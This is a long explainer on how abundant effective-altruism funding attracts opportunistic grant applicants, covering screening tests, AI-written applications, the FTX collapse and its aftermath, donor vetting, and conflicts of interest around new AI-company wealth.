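In an invented example, 600 sincere applicants and 400 opportunists apply to a funder that accepts 30% of the sincere applicants and 10% of the opportunists. If everyone it rejects applies to a second funder, opportunists make up 46% of that funder's applicants. If the second funder accepts each group at the same rates, 22% of its grantees will be opportunists, compared with 18% for the first. By the fifth funder, the figure is 38%, even though no funder has done anything wrong. The example exaggerates the effect because it assumes that each funder judges independently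 and that nobody gives up.

The problem grows with the number of funders. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money, lists 11 in 2026. Some donors make it worse by guessing what another funder would decide. One of Linch's colleagues spoke to several donors who had funded a project quickly because they were confident the LTFF would have funded it, but in some cases the LTFF had already rejected it.

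But a rejection isn't always a bad sign, since a funder may reject a project only because the money ran out. Linch pointed out that a new funder usually can't tell whether other funders rejected a project for good reasons, rejected it for bad or irrelevant ones, or never saw it. Having several independent funders also gives unusual projects more chances to get funded.

Stein-Perlman recommended asking the other funders. In 2023 Scott Alexander had suggested a private channel where grantmakers could request one another's views on an applicant. Linch said they were working on something similar, and Caleb Parikh of the LTFF said the fund had been exchanging information with one team at Open Philanthropy for about a year. Data protection made this hard for most applications.

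A commenter called Yellow objected that the reasons for not publishing a judgement were also reasons for not passing it around in private. Yellow thought funders should expose plagiarism and faked data publicly, but should each judge the quality of research independently. Otherwise an acquaintance's opinion of an applicant could spread from funder to funder. Another reader, weeatquince, was uncomfortable with grantmakers sharing anything they would not also tell the applicant.

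Linch agreed that funders should form their own views of published work in areas they understood. But Linch would share a specialist's opinion with funders from other fields, who might not have the time or contacts to find out that a supposedly new idea was standard. This addresses the practical problem better than the fairness problem, because applicants can't correct a mistake they never hear about.

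MacAskill warned in 2022 that if funders act independently, the most optimistic one decides whether a risky project goes ahead, but if each can in effect veto it, the most pessimistic one decides. He thought EA was already closer to being too cautious. When funders share opinions, they can therefore keep out some opportunists, but they can also make it harder for someone like Chen to get a second chance.

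Checking with other funders also takes time. Chen thought it was worth doing for grants above about $50,000, but Manifund had done it for only two of its first 20 or so grants. Chen suggested a channel that anyone could read but only grantmakers could post in, which would at least let applicants see what funders thought of them.

When the LTFF closed in 2026, its managers passed applications to a shared funding platform called Lightcone Commons if the applicants had given permission, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Asking permission helps with privacy, but applicants still may not learn what evaluators think of them. The platform uses a method developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, an evaluator who had worked with that fund praised it for shutting out people who tried to game the system and said the new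 platform would need to do the same.

### Tests that are harder to fake

CitizenTen had rejected purity tests, which would also fail as filters because anyone can learn to agree with a funder. Other people looked for tests that would be harder for an opportunist to pass.

MacAskill gave living on rice and beans as an example of a costly signal, meaning behaviour that shows sincerity because it is harder for someone who is faking to keep up. If someone lives this way and gives away part of their income, he takes seriously their claim to be morally motivated. A person who flies business class is much harder to judge, because they might be trying to save time for important work.

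Frugality works best as a signal over many years, because a few months of rice and beans would be a small sacrifice for a $50,000 grant. Expecting frugality also shuts out people who have a lot to offer but don't want to live that way, and MacAskill was glad that the movement could now appeal to them. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on the essay, added that the most convincing signals are often poor ways of doing good. A lawyer who works unpaid on appeals for death-row prisoners shows dedication, but might achieve more by working on wider reform.

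Woodside suggested looking for altruism that people had shown before they knew there was money in EA. He knew members who had volunteered throughout childhood, or had asked their families to donate to charity instead of buying them birthday presents. Opportunists can't do these things retroactively, but they can lie about them, and few grantmakers will check with an applicant's family. The test also favours people who discovered altruism early, and Woodside said it would work only until ambitious parents started training their children for it at the age of eight. When he applied it to himself, he concluded that he would trust himself "a bit but not a lot".

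He put more weight on past accomplishments, judged without relying on personal connections. Accomplishments are harder to fake in work with visible results, such as distributing bed nets, than in policy work. Rob Mitchell, another commenter, thought that more impersonal systems could also be fairer to people outside the original network. But talented beginners lack a track record, and CitizenTen did not want funders to give up on young people.

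Small first grants deal with that problem by paying for people to build a record, which the funder can judge before offering more. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students were running as a side project. Hazell cites this grant as one of Open Philanthropy's successes. The programme's first cohort had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 people at a time as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). A funder that insisted on an established organisation would not have made the grant.

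Some later funders have kept to this approach. The LTFF's successor expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* cites a first $25,000 as an example of a grant that can decide whether a pilot happens. Hazell mentions paying the second half of a grant only once agreed milestones are met, and Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* allows for paying longer or larger grants in instalments.

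Small grants limit the loss if an opportunist takes the first payment and disappears, but they work only if someone examines the results before paying again. The LTFF's rejections show that some grantmakers did. JamesÖz (2026), a grantmaker outside AI safety, describes in *What I didn't expect about being a funder* how hard it can be to get an honest account. JamesÖz cuts most groups' stated goals by at least half to estimate realistically what they will achieve, and always seems to hear bad news about organisations from somebody else. JamesÖz trusts a group much more when it reports its own failures. Such reports could become another costly signal, at least until applicants learn to report harmless failures.

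A reader of *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a 2025 essay that revisited CitizenTen's warning, proposed requiring "proof of novel work". Applicants would have to show that they had already done something new about the problem, such as a detailed analysis or a useful side project. The reader thought that neglected projects often offer the biggest gains but are easier to game, because funders know less about them and the applicants have less of a record. Work is harder to fake than enthusiasm, and a newcomer can produce it without knowing anyone. But the test would shut out people who cannot afford to work unpaid, or whose project needs equipment before it can start. Funders would also have to know the field well enough to recognise what is new, and the LTFF sometimes needed an outside scientist for that.

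### Applications written by AI

Artificial intelligence has since made the written part of an application a weaker test. *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, from the Research on Research Institute, describes how AI agents can now study a researcher's publications, a funder's criteria and past winning proposals, then produce a complete application. Applications to 12 research funders in six countries rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who collected the figures, think AI played a significant part, though other factors could explain some of the increase.

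Such applications take up reviewers' time and can also win funding. Northwestern Innovation Institute's *AI is changing who wins research grants* reported that proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were more likely to win money from the US National Institutes of Health and were closer to ideas that had already received funding. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reported a similar loss of originality in an analysis of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards.

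The studies covered academic funders and did not measure whether applicants were sincere. But the pattern resembles CitizenTen's prediction that people would try hard to show funders what they thought funders wanted. In the formula, AI can raise *q* by making applying easier and bring *f* closer to *s* by helping everyone sound equally committed. It also weakens proof of novel work if that proof is only a well-written analysis.

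Funders have begun to rely on other evidence. From October 2026, UKRI, the body that oversees Britain's research councils, is using in-person checks such as interviews for higher-risk awards. It is also testing whether its staff can reject weak applications before they reach reviewers. Rees and Wilsdon suggest using AI to compare what applicants claim with what they have done, but caution that this could favour people who have already succeeded over those early in their careers.

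## How was the warning read after FTX collapsed?

CitizenTen wrote the warning assuming that the money would keep coming, but it stopped seven months later, when FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year.

### What happened to the grants

Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy. In their public statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded the grants. They thought the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised.

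Six days later, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who were still owed money, and from others who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors (Stern, 2022, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*). The offer covered AI risk, biosecurity and longtermist community building. Open Philanthropy expected its standard for cost-effectiveness to rise, and warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of the applicants.

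One applicant reported that Open Philanthropy's form asked for the old Future Fund proposal and no new material. Open Philanthropy was therefore reassessing projects that the Future Fund had already approved. The results would still have been a poor test of the Future Fund's screening, because a project could fail only for missing Open Philanthropy's higher standard.

FTX's bankruptcy estate could try to recover money already paid to grantees and use it to repay creditors. A reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee grantees against such claims, and a staff member said it did not expect to. Another reader thought a guarantee might attract lawsuits, just as you probably wouldn't sue a student with no money who carelessly broke your leg, but might if the student were insured.

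Some of the money went back to the FTX estate. Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, repaid $26,786,503, which was everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

In May 2024 the FTX estate sued Habryka's organisation Lightcone and its legal parent, the Center for Applied Rationality, according to the court docket on PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). Lightcone said it had received about $4 million from FTX and had spent nearly all of it when FTX collapsed. It had offered the estate a large fraction of its remaining assets and cash, but the estate refused without making a counter-offer.

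According to a court filing about the Effective Ventures settlement, suing many of the smaller grant recipients would have been uneconomical. One of them donated the whole grant after the American deadline for claims had passed, splitting it between GiveWell's top charities and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty.

The estate's lawyers also criticized the grants themselves. In a lawsuit against Bankman-Fried and other former executives, they called the FTX Foundation's projects "frequently misguided and sometimes dystopian", according to Fortune (2023). They also alleged that the foundation "served little purpose other than to enhance the public stature of Defendants". Lawyers trying to recover money have a reason to describe the spending harshly, but neither complaint accuses applicants of faking their aims.

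### From vetting applicants to vetting donors

After FTX collapsed, members of the movement asked why they had trusted the person funding the grants, whereas CitizenTen's warning had been about the people applying for them.

Some people had been suspicious of Bankman-Fried for years. About half the staff of his trading firm, Alameda Research, had left at once in 2018. One of them recalled, in a comment on the Future Fund team's resignation, telling at least a handful of people at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail, which they probably took as an exaggeration. Habryka wrote that almost every EA leader he had spoken to told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied much more than most people, though none of them expected fraud on this scale. His sources had asked for confidentiality and seemed afraid of retaliation. Someone else who had asked around in 2021 heard only that the split at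 Alameda had been hard and that those who left felt cheated.

Grantmakers have the same problem with applicants when one funder's concerns never reach the next. The problem is worse with a donor, because the people who have concerns may depend on the donor's money.

Habryka had accepted FTX's money for Lightcone anyway. He thought it was acceptable to take money from people who seemed immoral, and he preferred FTX's money to Open Philanthropy's because Open Philanthropy could then spend its own on something better. He also expected FTX's money to come with more freedom. A reader suggested that grantees in this position should state their reservations publicly when they accept a grant, so that the donor would have to tolerate the criticism or be seen to punish it. The reader cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group that had often criticised its largest funder,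 Open Philanthropy. The reader did not think this had hurt the institute's chances of further grants.

In a separate forum discussion about how EA could have avoided the disaster, one participant argued that an old mafia boss should be free to buy malaria nets but should get no status in return. On this view, the mistake was letting Bankman-Fried become one of EA's public faces. Others proposed independent audits of large donors' finances, a whistleblowing system, and asking billionaires to move their money into a separate entity before anyone promised grants from it. A separate entity would have protected grantees if an honest donor went bankrupt, but it would have helped less in a case of fraud, because the bankruptcy estate could still have tried to recover the money.

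Several participants thought this was hindsight. In early 2022, about 40 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had given FTX a 1% chance of defaulting on customer funds that year. One participant argued that even a 1% risk deserved somebody's full attention. Another asked for a list of every other 1% risk and the names of people who should leave their jobs to investigate them.

A third participant thought that spending $10 million on such investigations would have been worthwhile even if they had uncovered only this case. The forecasters' own estimate supports this, because a 1% chance of losing the $16.5 billion that 80,000 Hours had credited to the FTX team is an expected loss of $165 million. An investigation might have stopped people from planning their careers around the fortune, though it could not have made the fortune real. The calculation also assumes that outsiders could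 have found a fraud that FTX's professional investors missed.

Charities did start checking donors more carefully. Effective Ventures said it had done so and had enlarged its legal teams. It commissioned an investigation from the law firm Mintz, which reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents and found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known about the fraud.

The Charity Commission, the regulator, examined how close the British charity had been to its donor. One trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to FTX's Future Fund. The commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that it was not always clear whom the two were acting for. The charity only began requiring new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest in October 2022, a month before the collapse. The commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against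 the charity's interests, and concluded that the trustees without FTX roles had moved quickly to protect its money once FTX failed.

### Too few funders

About ten anonymous members of the movement published a much broader critique of more than 20,000 words in early 2023, most of which they had written before the collapse. They argued that Open Philanthropy and FTX had dominated longtermist funding so thoroughly that people were afraid to disagree with these funders. A grantmaker who disliked an applicant's opinions might tell others, and the applicant could then lose every possible source of money.

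CitizenTen had warned funders against introducing purity tests, but the anonymous critics thought EA already had one. Funders and employers looked for "value-aligned" people, which was supposed to mean people who wanted to do as much good as possible. The critics said that in practice it meant accepting a set of views including longtermism and utilitarianism. If the critics were right, applicants were already telling funders what they wanted to hear, as CitizenTen had predicted, but many of those applicants were sincere people hiding their doubts.

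Their evidence was mostly their own experience, and they acknowledged that prominent funders had said they welcomed disagreement. Their one striking example was an essay about the danger of depending on cryptocurrency billionaires, which a writer had entered in a contest for criticism of EA before the collapse. The writer used a pseudonym for fear of career damage, and the essay did not win a prize.

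Among other reforms, the critics proposed that funders first remove bad-faith and obviously poor applications, then choose among the rest by lottery. Applicants would have less reason to flatter a grantmaker, since a perfect pitch would have no better odds than an adequate one. But a lottery doesn't remove opportunists who get through the first check, so if they make up 18% of the draw, they will make up about 18% of the winners. The funder would also give up trying to pick out exceptional projects, and the case for risky grants depends on those projects.

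The critics also wanted EA organisations to give staff more control and to hire more outside experts. One reader objected that these proposals conflicted, because an organisation that hired people who did not share its aims, and then let them run it, would soon have different aims.

### Did the collapse prove CitizenTen right?

CitizenTen had predicted that as funders gave away more, more insincere people would apply and the average grant would do less good. The collapse was a different problem, involving a fraudulent donor and a sudden shortage of money, and either problem could have occurred without the other.

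The collapse also kept the prediction from being fully tested. The Future Fund closed before the end of its first year and Open Philanthropy raised its standards, so EA became a less promising place to look for easy money.

CitizenTen's use of Goodhart's law could apply to donors too. Giving away a fortune is good evidence of altruism only until people start doing it to gain trust and status. A former colleague said Bankman-Fried had always seemed more interested in power than in doing good, but called this view uncharitable and asked readers to give it hardly any weight. CitizenTen wrote only about people seeking grants, so the post did not predict the fraud.

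Some people later remembered the period much as CitizenTen had described it. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, abrahamrowe (2026) wrote that you could basically get a project funded in the FTX era if you "had a pulse and sounded like an EA". That description does not fit the Future Fund's open call, which rejected 96% of applicants, though it may have fit regranting. The commenter Denkenberger replied that large funding gaps had remained even in biosecurity and nuclear security, and abrahamrowe conceded having painted "with too broad a brush".

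### The warning returns

In December 2025 a forum user called jenn quoted CitizenTen's post at length in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*. jenn thought the conversation about what abundant money does to a community built on trust had "barely started" when FTX collapsed. When jenn wrote, people at the AI company Anthropic were becoming rich, and many knew about EA and intended to donate. The company was rumoured to be planning to go public.

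jenn did not think the old problems had gone away in the meantime. In early 2024 the blogger Ozy had complained that parts of EA were attracted to travel, adventure and the company of famous people, when they should have been trying to get as much good as possible out of every dollar. jenn feared that new money would make these habits much worse.

One reader worried less about "some university student scamming a free trip" than about donors who still worked at AI companies or had much of their wealth in AI shares. The reader's main example was the campaign to pause or stop the development of more powerful AI, which could lower the value of those shares. Donors might decline to fund it, as they are entitled to, but people who hoped for grants might also stop writing in favour of a pause, and grantmakers might stop recommending pause groups to their other clients for fear of annoying the AI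 donors. Critics could then portray any organisation that took the money as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders.

Screening applicants would not help with this, because a researcher can sincerely decide that a pause is a bad idea without ever knowing how much the prospect of a grant influenced the decision. Rosenfeld had worried about the same thing among students in 2022.

The reader suggested that organisations find out how much of their funding came from people with a large stake in AI. A second reader called this the "bare minimum" and wanted members of the movement to disclose their own investments too. This reader admitted feeling happier when their brokerage account rose by 3% than when they heard that dangerous AI might be further away than expected. Donors can also remove a conflict of interest by giving up their shares. Moskovitz and Tuna had donated their stake in Anthropic,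 although the first reader pointed out that the recipient might now have the same conflict.

It is hard to tell whether money has changed someone's mind. When readers discussed this under abrahamrowe's essay in May 2026, Ben West said he knew of few convincing cases of people whom AI money had corrupted, and that the people others cited seemed to have held unusual views from the start. calebp replied that thoughtful people who had been corrupted would also have good-sounding reasons for what they did, so West might be asking for evidence that would rarely exist. West thought this gave too much weight to a theory with little support. If people disclose their financial interests, readers can decide how much to discount their opinions without having to settle whether money changed them.

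### How much new money is there?

Later that month, Ransohoff (2026) predicted in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that hundreds of billions of dollars in new philanthropic money would soon become available. The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the AI company OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company had a generous donation-matching programme for employees.

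A forum user who read the essay asked whether EA was now in "the vulture-feeding business". The user took from the essay an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion in new giving, and expected donors to use almost all of it according to EA principles. That expectation seems optimistic, since the OpenAI Foundation is not an EA funder. But the user was mainly concerned about publicity and, quoting CitizenTen, argued that a "37–100 billion dollar billboard" would attract scammers. The user asked for more discretion.

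A community builder called GV replied that the word "vultures" insulted both vultures and people who were rationally looking for funding. GV thought that many projects could do well under leaders who had not spent much time thinking about EA, and warned that nobody yet knew how much money would come. But GV was alarmed about what the money might do to the movement's culture and internal trust. GV proposed investing heavily in grantmaking, so that funders could keep examining applications properly, and in ways for funders to coordinate.

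The user mostly agreed, and accepted that people who saw EA as "just another job" might do good work. The remaining concern was scammers, but discretion would do little to keep them away because they can read about AI fortunes in the newspaper. A sincere outsider with a good project may need an announcement to learn that EA funders exist. GV's proposal also fits the shortage of grantmakers that Hazell described. Grantmakers take time to hire and train, so funders would need to start before most of the money arrives.

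The Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth would not remove the conflict of interest that jenn's reader described. They would keep the rest, and any who stayed at the company would still have an interest in its success.

A pledge is also different from a grant. The founders' shares could rise or fall before they sell or donate them, and the founders have not promised all of the money to EA causes. Ransohoff's figure for OpenAI is the value of a stake, and the foundation would have to sell most of it before it could spend the money. The $37 billion to $100 billion range is a forecast. The gap was large at FTX, where by the middle of 2022 the Future Fund's grants and investments came to less than 1% of what 80,000 Hours had counted as committed by the FTX team.

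Professional philanthropists have heard such predictions before. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) compared the excitement about AI money with earlier excitement over the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate most of their wealth, and over MacKenzie Scott's donations. The consultancy doubted that the money would be as transformative as people expected. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Asterisk took the forecasts more seriously and worried that the money would arrive faster than anyone could absorb it. The magazine also thought the technology industry had a mixed record with windfalls.

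Anthropic's wealth differs from FTX's in ways that matter for CitizenTen's warning. abrahamrowe called Anthropic a legitimate company and did not suspect fraud. The money also belongs to many people, so one donor's disgrace would not end all the grants. But a fall in Anthropic's share price would hurt most of these donors at once. Many of them will be new to giving, and an opportunist rejected by an experienced fund could approach them next.

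### Are opportunists coming back?

JamesÖz, a grantmaker who works outside AI safety, commented under abrahamrowe's essay that more organisations and individuals seemed to be "functionally cosplaying being interested in EA" to improve their chances of funding. Because JamesÖz reads applications, this is better evidence than the online remarks CitizenTen had collected. But JamesÖz named no cases, and Hazell's experience with AI safety grants was more reassuring.

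abrahamrowe described something closer to what Habryka had predicted in 2022. Some newcomers seemed mainly to want introductions to abrahamrowe's richer and more powerful friends, and many acquaintances were spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. abrahamrowe was also feeling the temptation personally. While leaving a job to start a small charity, abrahamrowe was getting offers of much better-paid work with no clear benefit to the world, and hearing that a move to San Francisco would multiply one's influence by 10 to 1,000.

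A reader called Mjreard suggested that people in San Francisco might simply disagree with abrahamrowe about what does the most good, and wanted to debate particular projects instead of a general mood. Denkenberger thought abrahamrowe's job offers were unusual. Probably thousands of well-qualified people in the movement could not find an EA job, and each opening attracted roughly 30 to 300 applicants. Such competition makes it harder for an opportunist to get a salary, but it is weaker evidence of how hard it is to get a small grant.

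Denkenberger agreed that the movement should limit grift, but pointed out that donors could also spend enormous sums without hiring anyone from EA, for example by giving cash to poor people through GiveDirectly or stockpiling protective equipment for the next pandemic. A donor who buys masks can count them and does not need to know whether the supplier cares about pandemics.
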